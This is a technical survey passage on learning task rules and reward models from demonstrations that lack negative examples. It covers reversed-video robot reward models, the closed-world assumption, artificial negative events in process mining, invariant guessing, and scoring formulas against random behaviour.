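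Cutting a successful video short gives a valid negative example only if the cut comes before the robot finishes. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) found that operators for some datasets keep recording for several frames after the task is done, and inspected ten recordings from each source to find the real end. Without this correction, a late cut may show a finished task, and RoboReward relies on its checking model to detect this. Late endings also distort ReWiND's target scores. If the cup reaches the plate at frame 12 of 16, the score at that frame is only 0.75, although the task is done. In a tenth of its reversed videos, ReWiND rewinds only the last three frames, to imitate near-successes. In this recording, the score would then fall while the cup sits on the plate.

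A few such errors do less damage here than in formula learning, where one wrong negative can rule out the intended formula, because a network minimises its average error over thousands of examples and can fit some of them badly. Averaging doesn't remove an error that affects every recording of a task, such as the falling score for a bell that has already rung.

### Failures that no alteration produces

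Reversing a recording changes the order of its frames, cutting it removes some of them, and pairing it with a new instruction leaves them unchanged. Every frame therefore shows a situation that a competent demonstrator encountered. No frame shows nuts scattered across a table, a lid knocking into a bowl or a gripper wiping without a cloth, unless that happened in a demonstration.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested whether reward models detect such failures. They trained ReWiND on Open X-Embodiment and compared its judgments, and those of two other models, with people's rankings of real RoboArena runs. The models matched people's rankings on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, and on 52% to 62% for tool use. Guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot spills some of the nuts it is pouring onto a plate, but ReWiND's score rises throughout.

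Tian and colleagues blame the shortage of real failures in training. Their comparison doesn't show that reversed videos in particular are the cause, because the other two models use different substitutes for real failures and also did badly. One of those two, which prompts GPT-5, improved by about 8% on simple tasks when the prompt included videos of real failures. Written descriptions of the failures hardly helped.

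Robometer, which shares several authors with ReWiND, combines reversed videos and mismatched instructions with real failed runs. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues measured how well its scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful runs in unfamiliar scenes, where 1 again means a perfect order. A version trained only to estimate progress scored 0.31. Also training it to choose the better of two videos, without any failed runs, raised this to 0.54, and adding the failed runs raised it to 0.64. Altered recordings can therefore help a model judge real failures, although part of the first gain may come from the new training goal.

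The same team used RoboReward to train a robot and found that RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object. This is surprising, since training on changed instructions should teach a model to catch that error. The robot's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer.

In the broadest test, from November 2026, Liang, Lin and colleagues ran 27 reward models and general-purpose models on 1,117 videos of real robot runs, hand-labelled for when each part of the task was achieved or lost. No model tracked the losses reliably. The smaller RoboReward model detected 4.4% of the moments when the task went backwards. Its five grades are too coarse to register most changes, and its designers meant it to grade whole runs. It did much better at grading whole runs, and the tenth it scored highest contained about twice as many complete successes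 as a random tenth.

Robometer recognised 26% of the backward moments, and more than four in five of its alarms were false. It did better when a robot achieved something and then lost it, catching more than half of these cases. So did a version of Robo-Dopamine, which also learns from reversed video. This fits the idea that training on reversed video helps a model recognise failures that resemble reversed success, but Robometer was also trained on real failures. In practice, robots rarely achieve something and then lose it, and most backward moments end a failed attempt or follow a drop.

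Wrong placements were harder to detect, and none of the specialised models detected more than half of them. Changing the instruction can in principle produce examples of this failure, since a video of a cup going onto a red plate becomes a wrong placement when paired with "put the cup on the blue plate". However, such a pair can't show a robot fumbling on the way to the plate.

Training on real failures does not fully solve the problem either. VLAC-Cut, which was trained on runs with failures, setbacks and recoveries, was the best of the specialised models at detecting backward moments from a single camera. Yet it gave a final score typical of success to about half of the runs with a missing effect or a broken requirement.

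Two other projects create new footage of failures. *DenseReward* (2026) simulates collisions, missed grasps and drops, and assigns target scores that rise until the mishap and then decay. *FailureGen* (2026) uses a video-generating model to put the motion from a recorded failure into a successful scene. In a preliminary test, a failure detector trained with these videos found 33 of 36 failures, compared with 28 when it had only real data. Both methods can show a spill or a collision that no demonstrator caused, but only if someone has thought to simulate that kind of failure or has already recorded one.

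## Treating everything unobserved as forbidden

The generators described so far label some unseen runs as failures. A learner can also label every unseen run as a failure. This is the closed-world assumption, which Reiter (1978) formulated for databases in *On Closed World Data Bases*. Under this assumption, any fact that the database neither contains nor implies counts as false.

Reiter's first example is an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. Someone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse will conclude that the flight doesn't connect those cities. Another example has four teachers, three students and a record of four teacher-student pairs. The records alone don't imply that any teacher does not teach student B, because they include no negative facts. Under the closed-world assumption, the two teachers with no recorded link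 to B do not teach B. Writing out the eight missing pairs as negative facts would also work, but in most databases such facts far outnumber the positive ones.

Reiter warns that leaving the negatives implicit "presumes total knowledge about the domain". If nobody knows whether a certain teacher has a certain student, omitting the pair still denies it. The closed-world assumption can also produce a contradiction. If a database states only that P or Q is true, it proves neither, so the assumption makes both false. Reiter showed that this can't happen if the database is consistent and contains only plain facts and simple if-then rules. A list of demonstrations contains only plain facts, so the assumption never contradicts it, even when the assumption is wrong.

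The laboratory database has two entries, bew and bwe. The closed-world assumption treats all other traces as failures, including the four unseen successes. Every consistent formula must then accept exactly the two demonstrations, as b AND F e AND F w does. The learner therefore doesn't generalise, and its formula will wrongly reject each new kind of successful visit.

### Forbidding the next step

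Process mining reconstructs workflows from event logs, the records that office software keeps of who did what and when. A log of licence applications might contain thousands of traces, but none would show the steps that the rules prevented. A model that allows any step in any order fits every log, just as the formula "true" does. Researchers in this field call it a flower model, after the shape of its diagram.

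Forbidding every unrecorded trace would be hopeless here. Goedertier, Martens and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Process Discovery with Artificial Negative Events*, consider five steps that can happen in any order and that the process can repeat as a group. One round allows 120 sequences, up to two rounds allow 14,520, and up to three allow more than 1.7 million. They therefore apply the closed-world assumption to single steps. An artificial negative event is a note at one position in a trace that a particular step could not have happened there. Their program, AGNEs, produces these notes as follows:

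1. It merges identical traces.
2. At each position in each trace, it considers every step other than the one that actually happened.
3. It looks for a trace in the log with the same preceding events in which the other step did happen at that position.
4. If it finds none, it records a negative event.
5. It copies a random sample of the negative events back into the full log, so that they don't swamp the positive ones. In the experiments, each had an 8% chance of inclusion.

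A decision-tree learner then finds the conditions under which each step can happen. The program assembles these conditions into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places to show which steps are currently possible.

One of two settings that make the assumption milder is the length of the history that has to match. In the paper's example, one applicant takes car lessons, arranges insurance, sits the theory exam and then takes the practical car exam. Another takes motorcycle lessons, sits the theory exam, arranges insurance and then takes the practical motorcycle exam. If the program compares whole histories, it correctly forbids the motorcycle exam after car lessons. If it looks back only one event, it loses this rule, because the motorcycle exam can directly follow the theory exam. With a shorter history, the program forbids less, so it makes fewer mistakes but misses rules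 that connect distant steps.

The other setting concerns concurrency, where steps can happen in either order. If the program treats insurance and the theory exam as independent, it also searches reordered versions of the traces. It then does not forbid the first applicant from sitting the exam before arranging insurance, although no applicant in the log did so after car lessons. An expert can specify which steps are independent, or the program can infer this from frequent patterns in the log.

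### Results on event logs

Goedertier and colleagues tested AGNEs on 34 artificial logs. They scored each model by averaging the percentage of recorded events it allowed and the percentage of negative events it blocked. A flower model scores 50%. On the 19 logs with enough variety to hold some traces back for testing, AGNEs scored 94%, and the best two of four competing programs scored 95%. On logs with the highest level of mixed noise, which included missing and swapped events, AGNEs scored 93%, one competitor scored 92%, and the other three scored between 48% and 69%.

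These scores partly rely on the closed-world assumption, because the negative events in the test are artificial too. A model loses points for allowing a legitimate step that the log happens to lack. Goedertier and colleagues also report scores for the original process models, which show how often this happens. In 32 of the 33 logs that had an original model, that model blocked at least 97% of the negative events. In the remaining log it allowed 27%, so more than a quarter of the supposedly impossible steps were possible. That process contains two steps that can be repeated at will, and its 300 traces included 269 different ones.

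A log from a European telecom company was harder. It recorded how staff passed 18,721 customer cases between 127 queues, of which the researchers kept the 40 busiest. AGNEs scored 80% and the best competitor 92%. Goedertier and colleagues attributed the gap to AGNEs handling only small combinations of conditions at a time. The company's system let staff send any case to any queue, so the negative events in this log recorded only what staff had not done, rather than anything the system prevented. Such events are fine for describing how an office works, which was the purpose of the study, but they would be a poor basis for a rule about what staff may do.

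In a follow-up study, *Improved Artificial Negative Event Generation to Enhance Process Event Logs* (2012), vanden Broucke, De Weerdt and colleagues counted the errors directly. They used a log of 350 licence applications from a known process, so they could check every negative event. They also changed the program to accept a matching history anywhere in a trace. The original required the two steps to be at the same position in their traces, so a single extra loop earlier in one trace prevented a match.

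| Method | Negative events | Wrong | Correct ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid every step except the one that happened | 47,350 | 2,484 | 0 |
| Original method, whole history | 45,508 | 642 | 0 |
| New matching, last three events | 44,866 | 0 | 0 |
| New matching, last event only | 42,382 | 0 | 2,484 |

The result with three events is perfect, but it comes from a single, favourable log. Even the crudest method was wrong only 5% of the time, which vanden Broucke and colleagues take as a sign that the log covered most of what the process allowed. The program can suggest a length by measuring the distance between steps that depend on each other, so three was not a lucky guess, but it can only measure dependencies that appear in the log.

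### Weighting negative events by confidence

A negative event is either present or absent in these methods, however thin the evidence for it. In *Determining Process Model Precision and Generalization with Weighted Artificial Negative Events* (2014), the same group gave each one a weight between 0 and 1. To find the weight of step y after a certain history, the program goes to every place in the log where y happened and compares the preceding events with that history, working backwards until they differ. The weight is the unmatched fraction of the history, at the place where the match is longest:

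weight = 1 − (longest match ÷ length of the history)

Suppose the history is a, b, c, and y happened only once in the log, after e, a, f, c. Comparing the two sequences backward from the end, c matches c, but b doesn't match f, so the comparison stops there. Only one of the history's three events has matched, so the weight is the unmatched share, 2/3. The weight is 0 if y has followed the entire history, and 1 if y has never followed the same last event.

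Vanden Broucke and colleagues used the weights to score existing process models. A model loses more points for allowing a step with a high weight. On 20 of 21 artificial logs, the original model scored at least 0.97 out of 1 for precision, and a flower model tested on another log scored 0.12. Wrong negative events generally had lower weights than correct ones, and the gap widened as the log became more complete, but on some very incomplete logs the wrong events kept high weights. The weights also don't account for frequency, so a single stray trace can reduce a weight to zero.

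### Seven forbidden continuations

With whole histories, the two laboratory demonstrations give seven negative events:

| Visit so far | Seen next | Forbidden next | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | b | e | right, since entry needs a badge first |
| nothing | b | w | wrong, since wbe succeeds |
| b | e or w | b | wrong, since bbe succeeds |
| be | w | b or e | both wrong, since beb and bee succeed |
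| bw | e | b or w | both right, since the visitor never enters |

Of the seven negative events, three are right and four are wrong. A learner that obeys all seven can accept only bew and bwe, the same result as forbidding whole traces. The approach is milder only if the history is shorter, the program accounts for reorderings, or the learner may ignore some negative events.

Weighting does not help here. The five negative events that have a history all get a weight of 1, because in neither demonstration does the forbidden step follow the same last event. Three of the five are wrong, but such a short log contains no evidence against them. The two negative events at the start have no history, so the formula would divide by zero.

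Telling the program that a wait can come at any point helps a little. It can then move the wait in bew to the front, which gives wbe, so it no longer forbids waiting at the start. Three wrong negative events remain, all about showing a badge or entering a second time. Reordering the demonstrations can't show that repetition is allowed, because neither contains any.

A shorter history could make matters worse. Suppose the demonstrator also performs wbe. Comparing whole histories now gives ten negative events, seven right and three wrong. Looking back only one event removes three of the right ones. One of these forbids entry after an initial wait, which is the rule the learner needs. It disappears because entry follows a wait in bwe, where the visitor has already shown a badge. The three wrong ones remain because no demonstration contains a repeated badge or entry. Shortening the history helps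 with missing combinations of familiar steps, but the errors here come from steps that the demonstrator had no reason to take.

### Guesses that later runs can withdraw

Software verification has a version of this problem in which wrong guesses can be corrected. An invariant is a condition that is true in every state a program can reach, where a state is the values of the program's variables at one moment. Engineers want invariants that exclude as many unreachable states as possible, because a tight invariant can help prove that a program never does something dangerous. Running the program shows some of the reachable states but never shows that a state is unreachable, so the condition "true", which excludes nothing, again fits all the data.

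Xia, Deshmukh and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Template-Free Invariant Generation*, supply the missing examples by guessing. Their method, InvGen, repeats the following steps:

1. Run the program with random timing and add every state it visits to the list of reached states.
2. Remove any of these states from the list of states guessed to be unreachable.
3. Pick some unseen states at random and add them to the list of guesses.
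4. If anything has changed, look for a short formula that accepts every reached state and rejects nearly all the guessed ones.
5. Stop once the formula has survived a chosen number of runs in a row.

The worked example is Peterson's algorithm, which stops two processes from using a shared resource at the same time. Each process raises a flag when it wants access. In the first run only one process acts, and the method guesses that two states with the other flag raised are unreachable. It then learns the formula "the other flag is always down". In the next run the other process acts, which refutes the formula and reaches a state the method had guessed was unreachable. The method withdraws that guess and learns a new formula.

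Xia and colleagues tested six programs and checked each final formula with Spin, a tool that verifies models of concurrent programs:

| Program | Reachable states | States visited | Runs survived by the final formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer and consumer | 1.03 million | 2,496 | 119 |
| Distributed lock server | 12,200 | 183 | 92 |
| Dining philosophers | 492,000 | 136 | 102 |
| Alternating bit protocol | infinitely many | 517 | 120 |
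| Leader election | 26,000 | 63 | 95 |
| Train gate | 16.8 million | 410 | 74 |

All six formulas were true invariants, even though the method had visited at most 1.5% of the reachable states. Every formula also survived more than 72 runs. Surviving 72 random runs gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs satisfy the formula. Each revision took 2.5 seconds or less on average.

These checks show that the formulas are not too narrow, but not that they are tight, which was the reason for guessing. The formula "true" would also pass Spin's check and hold in any number of runs. Xia and colleagues present the 72-run test as evidence of tightness, but it measures only how often a run breaks the formula. They also compared some of the formulas with known safety properties. A tight invariant should imply such a property, but for two examples they report the reverse implication, from the safety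 property to the invariant. The experiments therefore do not show how many unreachable states the formulas exclude.

### Why a fixed set of demonstrations offers no such correction

Withdrawing guesses works for invariants because any state that a run visits is reachable by definition, so no one has to judge whether it is. Xia and colleagues also assume that every possible choice of which process acts next has some chance of occurring. With enough runs of a given length, every state reachable within that length will almost surely appear, exposing every wrong guess about those states. Runs never confirm a correct guess, but they never remove one either.

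A learner with a fixed set of demonstrations can't test its guesses on another run. If it guesses that ebw and wbe are both failures and only one of them is, both stay on the list, because bew and bwe don't show which guess is wrong. The learner would need some other reason to revise a guess, such as finding that a different label would make the demonstrator's behaviour less surprising.

Generating more visits with a robot or a simulator doesn't solve the problem, because a run only proves that a visit is possible, and a possible visit may still break the rules. A simulated visitor may well walk in without a badge, and a learner that treated that visit like a newly reached program state would add ebw to the successes. A run is enough to show that a program state is reachable, but new examples of successful visits have to come from somebody who is following the rules.

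More demonstrations would solve the problem if they were varied enough. If the visitor chose among the six successful visits at random, the four missing ones would all appear within 12.5 further visits on average, and the learner could withdraw each wrong guess when a visit contradicted it. Even then, wbe would have a 16% chance of not appearing in ten visits. But real people have habits, and a visitor who always has the badge ready will never perform wbe.

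### When the assumption is reasonable

The closed-world assumption is safest when the log is long, there are few event types and the process has no optional steps. How long the log must be depends on how often each history occurs. Suppose a legitimate step follows a history one time in ten. If that history occurs 50 times, the chance that the step never follows it in the log is about 0.5%, but if it occurs only twice, the chance is 81%. In the laboratory log, the history b occurs twice, and the histories be and bw occur once each. Adding event types increases the number of possible histories, which leaves fewer examples of each.

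Even a long log may omit a harmless optional step that people rarely take, such as a second badge, and the learner would then wrongly treat that step as forbidden. Treating unobserved behaviour as forbidden would suit a laboratory whose software rejects a second badge and locks the door after one entry, because the missing behaviour would be impossible there. In a log of voluntary behaviour, a missing step may still be possible.

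Recent work in process mining still has this problem. *Synthesizing Petri Nets from Labelled Petri Nets using Token Trail Regions* (2026) notes that process discovery implicitly treats the log as a specification. When the log lacks relevant behaviour, the methods the paper extends tend to produce a model that is too general or not meaningful. The paper's method lets people add partial models and hand-written pieces of behaviour to the log, so an expert who knew that a second badge was harmless could include that behaviour.

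Language models may make a looser form of the same assumption. *Detecting Undesired Process Behavior by Means of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) uses a language model to look for undesired steps in a purchasing log, with the three most frequent traces in the prompt as a guide. The model flagged a change of storage location, possibly because none of those three traces contained one. The change was probably inefficient, so the verdict was plausible, but a rare step taken for good reason would also be missing from the frequent traces.

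Some logs come with real judgments of which traces are good or bad, so the learner doesn't have to guess. *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* (2025) starts from traces already labelled as desirable or undesirable, for instance because of delays or violations. It finds patterns that separate the two and builds a model for each resulting group. In its worked example, one model covers two thirds of the desirable traces and none of the undesirable ones. The remaining third are still labelled desirable, even though that model doesn't cover them.

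## Comparing the demonstrator with random behaviour

Even with a fixed set of demonstrations, a learner can get implied negative evidence by comparing the demonstrator's behaviour with that of someone who isn't attempting the task. If the demonstrator always shows a badge before entering the laboratory and random visitors seldom do, the difference is evidence for a rule about badges.

*Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) scores a formula by how much closer the demonstrations come to satisfying it than an agent that picks its actions at random. If the random agent sometimes satisfies the intended formula, the formula only gets a lower score, whereas a wrong negative example could rule it out.

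### Counting skipped steps

The method needs a model of the environment in the form of a Markov decision process. This lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of each next state, which depend only on the current state and action. Most such models also include rewards, but Kasenberg and Scheutz leave them out and record which propositions are true in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the uniformly random policy gives every available action the same probability.

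One could simply compare how often the demonstrator and the random policy satisfy a formula. Kasenberg and Scheutz decided against this because it treats a run that breaks "always p" once like a run in which p never holds. They measure violation cost instead, which is the smallest number of steps one would have to skip for the rest of the run to satisfy the formula. Later steps count for less, by a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

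violation cost = smallest possible sum of γ^t over the skipped steps t

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), a companion paper by the same two researchers, gives a simple example. A vacuum-cleaning robot that should keep every room clean waits three steps for a puddle to evaporate. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701. Formulas in this work apply to runs that never end, and discounting keeps the total penalty finite. A run gets the maximum penalty, 1/(1 − γ) or 100, if every step is skipped or if no choice of skips can satisfy the formula. Kasenberg and Scheutz admit that discounting is debatable. At 0.99, a violation after 100 steps counts little more than a third as much as one at the start.

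The score is a difference between two costs, and lower is better:

score = violation cost of the demonstrations − violation cost of the random policy

The formula "true" scores zero because neither the demonstrator nor the random agent has to skip a step to satisfy it, so both costs are zero. The formula "false" also scores zero, because both costs are at the maximum. To score higher, a formula must be "difficult to satisfy without attempting to", as Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) put it in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*.

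The method also favours formulas with fewer symbols. It returns a Pareto front, the formulas that no other formula found in the search beats on both length and score, because it doesn't set a fixed trade-off between the two. Someone then has to choose a formula from the front.

### Scoring the laboratory visits

In the example of the 27 laboratory visits, assume for simplicity that each skipped step adds a penalty of 1, with no discount, and that a visit that skipping can't repair gets a penalty of 3. Under the intended formula, ebe gets a penalty of 1, because skipping the first entry leaves be, and eww gets a penalty of 3, because no skip can supply a badge. The random visitor's penalty is the average over all 27 visits.

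| Formula | Symbols | Random visitor's cost | Score from bew and bwe | Score after adding wbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F e | 2 | 0.89 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| F b AND F e | 5 | 1.67 | −1.67 | −1.67 |
| F e AND (NOT e U b), intended | 7 | 2.26 | −2.26 | −2.26 |
| b AND F e | 4 | 2.30 | −2.30 | −1.96 |
| b AND F e AND F w | 7 | 2.78 | −2.78 | −1.78 |

With two demonstrations, the score rejects the three formulas that are too broad, but it ranks the last formula best, which is too narrow because it accepts only the two demonstrations. The intended formula isn't on the Pareto front, because b AND F e is shorter and scores slightly better.

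After a third demonstration, wbe, the intended formula ranks above the others in the table. The two narrow formulas are now penalized for rejecting a visit, but they remain candidates, whereas a learner that requires perfect agreement would drop them immediately.

### SlimChance: trying and failing

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method in two small simulated worlds. They used genetic programming, which keeps a population of formulas and repeatedly recombines and alters the better ones. Each run had a population of 100 and lasted 50 generations, and they did 20 runs for each version of the score. They searched only for formulas that begin with G (always).

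SlimChance has a good state and a bad state. At each step the agent either tries or doesn't. Trying leads to the good state 1% of the time and to the bad state otherwise, while not trying always leads to the bad state. The demonstrator wants to satisfy G good, so it always tries. In three runs of ten steps each, it reached the good state once.

The first version of the score uses only the states visited, and from these a demonstrator who tries and fails looks much like one who never tries. To avoid giving credit for steps that nobody saw, it is calculated as if the demonstrator acts randomly after the recording ends. G good and the impossible formula G false received the same score, −0.3139852. The correct formula was on the Pareto front in 2 of the 20 runs, and G false was on it in the other 18.

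However, the exact tie may come from the way the program calculated the costs. The shared score equals −3 × (1 − 0.99^11), which depends only on the number and length of the runs. One run did reach the good state, and G good doesn't require skipping that step, so by the definition of violation cost G good should have scored about −0.85 and G false exactly 0. The weakness is still real, because without that one lucky step G good would have scored about +0.14 and lost to G false, and there is a 74% chance that none of 30 attempts reaches the good state.

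The second version of the score is based on a policy that copies the demonstrator's action in any situation the demonstrator has been in and acts randomly everywhere else. It uses the policy's expected cost over all possible outcomes, so luck during the recording matters much less. An agent that always tries would be in the good state on an expected 1% of steps, compared with 0.5% for a random agent. That small advantage gave G good a score of −0.46, and the formula was on the Pareto front in all 20 runs.

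This was an easy test, though, because only three two-symbol formulas begin with G (G good, G true and G false), so the correct formula had to beat only the two trivial ones to reach the front. Longer formulas scored better. "Always, good now or at the next step" scored −0.94, about twice as well, because one visit to the good state satisfies it at two steps. It was also on the front in five runs. A user who cared more about score than length would have chosen a rule that the demonstrator wasn't following.

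### CleaningWorld: a simpler formula wins

In CleaningWorld, a robot has to vacuum a dirty room before its battery runs out. Each vacuuming step removes one unit of dirt and uses one unit of battery, and the robot can dock to recharge. The demonstrator followed the formula G ((X vacuum) U roomClean), which means that at every point the next action must be to vacuum until the room is clean.

The room started with five units of dirt and the robot with three units of battery. The robot vacuumed twice, recharged, vacuumed twice more and recharged again, which left one unit of dirt when the recording stopped. Nothing in the robot's world is random, so all three demonstrations were identical. The robot could not fully obey its formula without draining its battery, and the room was never clean in any recording.

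| Formula | Symbols | Score from states | Score from actions | Runs on the front, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G roomClean | 2 | −208.70 | −72.74 | 20 with either score |
| G F roomClean | 3 | −216.91 | −75.16 | 20 with either score |
| G ((X vacuum) U roomClean) | 5 | −215.79 | −75.11 | 0 |

G roomClean scores well, even though the room was dirty throughout the recording, because the score reflects what is likely to happen afterwards. The recording ends with one unit of dirt left and a charged battery, so a robot that acts randomly from then on has a good chance of finishing, much better than one that acts randomly from the start.

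The search found the formula that generated the behaviour, but G F roomClean (the room is clean again and again, forever) is shorter and scores better, so the generating formula never reached the Pareto front. Some formulas were on the front because of tiny calculation errors. For example, "Always eventually (undock until roomClean)" is logically equivalent to G F roomClean but scored 0.0003 better.

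Kasenberg and Scheutz reply that the shorter formulas, and G roomClean in particular, arguably describe the behaviour better than the generating formula, since they are simpler and lead to the same behaviour. This is a fair defence of G roomClean in this world. Every dirty step adds to its violation cost and vacuuming is the only way to remove dirt, so an agent that minimises the cost will vacuum as soon as it can. The defence is weaker for G F roomClean, which has no violation cost as long as the room eventually gets clean, even if the robot first idles on its charger for a hundred steps.

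The formulas also differ outside this world, which matters because Kasenberg and Scheutz want to apply learned formulas to new problems. G roomClean implies the generating formula, which in turn implies G F roomClean, so the method returned one formula that is stricter than the original and one that is looser. If a person could also clean the room, G F roomClean would accept a run in which the robot left all the work to that person, but the generating formula would not. G roomClean rejects every run that begins with a dirty floor, however well the robot cleans it, so it is a poor test of whether a run succeeded, though it can still work as an objective for a robot to optimise.

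The search was also slow. In CleaningWorld, which has only 77 states and five actions, it took an average of about nine hours with the action-based score and more than five hours with the state-based score. Kasenberg and Scheutz call the approach "certainly intractable" for much larger problems.

Their follow-up with Thomas Arnold illustrates the effect of this limit with a robot that should give care only if the patient's most recent signal was consent. Kasenberg and colleagues first tried inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. Its rewards depended only on the current state, which doesn't record the last signal, and the resulting robot did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of steps in each of 500 trials. A temporal formula can easily express the rule, but they expected their own search to take a long time to find such a long formula, and they don't report trying.

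### Rules that random behaviour rarely breaks

The method assumes that the task is whatever distinguishes the demonstrator's behaviour from random behaviour. A rule that a random agent would hardly ever break therefore has little effect on the score, however important the rule is.

Suppose the laboratory door stays locked until someone shows a badge. A random visitor can never enter before showing a badge, so F b AND F e has the same violation cost as the intended formula on every possible visit. The two formulas therefore get the same score, and the method selects F b AND F e, which has five symbols and ignores the order of the two events. A robot that followed this formula in a laboratory with an unlocked door could enter before showing a badge.

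A random agent may also rarely break a rule because it seldom gets far enough to do so. In CleaningWorld, a rule against vacuuming a clean floor would probably gain little, since a random robot tends to run out of battery while the floor is still dirty. Rules about the last stages of a difficult task generally have this problem, because a random agent seldom reaches the point where an almost competent agent would make mistakes.

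*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates a similar effect with a related measure. The measure is how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, at whatever level of skill fits best, than by assuming that it acts uniformly at random. A mouse that chooses between left and right and always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19, and if it chooses at random, it scores zero.

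They then applied the measure to an agent crossing a windy grid beside a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, and the agent followed the optimal policy each time. Its score for the true goal still fell as the goal grew. More policies do well when a task is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for the goal.

### Habits that look like rules

The opposite error occurs when the demonstrator, for reasons unrelated to the task, regularly does something that a random agent would not. All three demonstrations in the laboratory table include a wait. Adding "and wait at some point" to the intended formula improves its score from −2.26 to −2.67, because most random visits don't combine a wait with a badge and a later entry. Only its three additional symbols count against the extra rule. One visit without a wait, such as bbe, would reverse the order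 of the two scores.

This error also occurred in the windy grid. MacDermott and colleagues repeated the measurement without specifying the goal, and let the program find the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour. This time the score stayed high as the true goal grew. The agent went to the nearest goal squares because that was efficient, so its goal appeared narrower than it was, covering only those squares.

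They also point out that the choice of variables matters a great deal. If goals can be about the agent's own actions, every agent that acts predictably looks as goal-directed as possible. Temporal formulas carry the same risk when their propositions describe actions, as they do in CleaningWorld, because any fixed routine can then become a rule.

In another experiment, Kasenberg and colleagues ran their method on demonstrators that weren't following any rule. In each of 50 trials, they gave every square of a four-by-four grid a random reward and recorded an agent collecting as much reward as it could. The method still returned formulas, and agents that followed them often earned nearly as much as the demonstrator. Kasenberg and colleagues see this as a strength, because a formula can be a useful prediction even when nobody intended it. It is also a reason for caution when the goal is to learn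 what is forbidden, because the method can turn a preference for some squares into a rule about where the agent must go, and the score alone can't distinguish the two.

### Choosing a better comparison

Some later work compares the demonstrator with something more informative than random behaviour. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) learns formulas that separate desirable strategies from undesirable ones, both produced by reinforcement learning. An undesirable strategy can be competent enough to reach the late stages of a task and make a mistake there. However, someone has to know which strategies are undesirable. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017) compares the demonstrator with random actions, but uses the probability that those actions satisfy the formula.

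*Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) challenges the more basic assumption that demonstrations contain the whole specification. Its method learns from demonstrations how to move and lets a person add requirements as formulas. A person could state the badge rule directly, even if the locked door had kept it out of the data.

As a remedy, Kasenberg and Scheutz suggested that the learner could invent a new environment with the same propositions and ask the demonstrator to perform the task there. They left this for future work. The approach resembles the search for distinguishing traces in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, except that the demonstrator would perform the task instead of judging a trace. If the laboratory door were unlocked and a visitor still showed the badge first every time, that would be evidence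 for a rule about the order, which the learner could not detect while the door was locked.

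## Asking how likely success would be by chance

Violation cost measures how badly a run breaks a formula. A simpler approach is to check only whether a run satisfies the formula, and to calculate the probability that a random run would too, called the formula's chance rate. For a laboratory visitor who acts uniformly at random, the chance rate of F e is 19/27, or 70%, so two demonstrations that include an entry are weak evidence that entering matters. The chance rate of the intended formula is 6/27, or 22%, so two visits that satisfy it are harder to attribute to chance.

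### The size principle

People often learn a new concept from a few examples and no counterexamples. In 1998, Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, explained this with an assumption about where the examples come from. If they are random draws from the concept, a smaller concept makes each of them more probable. Tenenbaum called this the size principle. For n examples that all belong to a concept with |h| members:

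probability of the examples = (1 ÷ |h|)^n

The intended formula accepts six visits, so it gives each a probability of 1/6, while F e accepts 19 and gives each 1/19. The two demonstrations, bew and bwe, are therefore about ten times as probable under the intended formula as under F e. With five demonstrations the ratio would be more than 300, even though nobody has labelled any visit a failure.

Tenenbaum tested the size principle on six people. On each of 216 trials, dots on a screen stood for healthy levels of insulin and cholesterol, and participants guessed the rectangle that contained all the healthy levels. Their rectangles extended further beyond the dots when the dots were widely spread, and less far when there were more dots. A learner that always picks the smallest rectangle containing the dots would not go beyond them at all, and one that ignores the size principle would go as far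 beyond 50 dots as beyond two. The size principle, combined with an expectation about how large such rectangles usually are, fitted the guesses closely.

However, Tenenbaum had told the participants that the dots were random examples from the rectangle. The experiment is evidence that people reason this way when they believe the examples are random, but not that people choose examples at random when they demonstrate a task.

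The size principle also fails if the examples were picked without regard to the concept. Suppose a supervisor takes two visits at random from the laboratory's records and happens to judge both successful. The rule had no effect on which visits were picked, so they support a narrow formula no more than a broad one, as long as both formulas accept them. The principle would apply if somebody had asked the visitor to show two correct visits.

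Tenenbaum's model averages over all concepts, giving more weight to the more probable ones, rather than committing to one. Suppose the five formulas in the first table of this report (true, F e, F b AND F e, the intended formula and b AND F e) are equally plausible at the outset. After bew and bwe, the weighted average gives wbe a 49% chance of being acceptable and ebw a 14% chance. These probabilities are sensible, since wbe is in fact a success and ebw a failure. The most probable formula alone, b AND F e, would reject both.

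### Deriving the score

In 2018 Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues built a specification learner on a similar idea, in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*. Their model allows some traces to be likelier by chance than others, and it allows the demonstrator to fail sometimes. Write c for a formula's chance rate and s for the rate at which the demonstrator satisfies it. The score then follows in four steps:

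1. Assume that the demonstrator satisfies the formula at rate s and is otherwise as random as possible. This is the principle of maximum entropy, which adds no assumption beyond the success rate.
2. The accepted traces then share a total probability of s, in proportion to how likely each is by chance. By chance alone their total would be c, so each accepted trace is s/c times as likely as it would be by chance. Each rejected trace is (1 − s)/(1 − c) times as likely.
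3. Multiply these factors over all n demonstrations, and estimate s as the share of them that satisfy the formula.
4. Take the logarithm:

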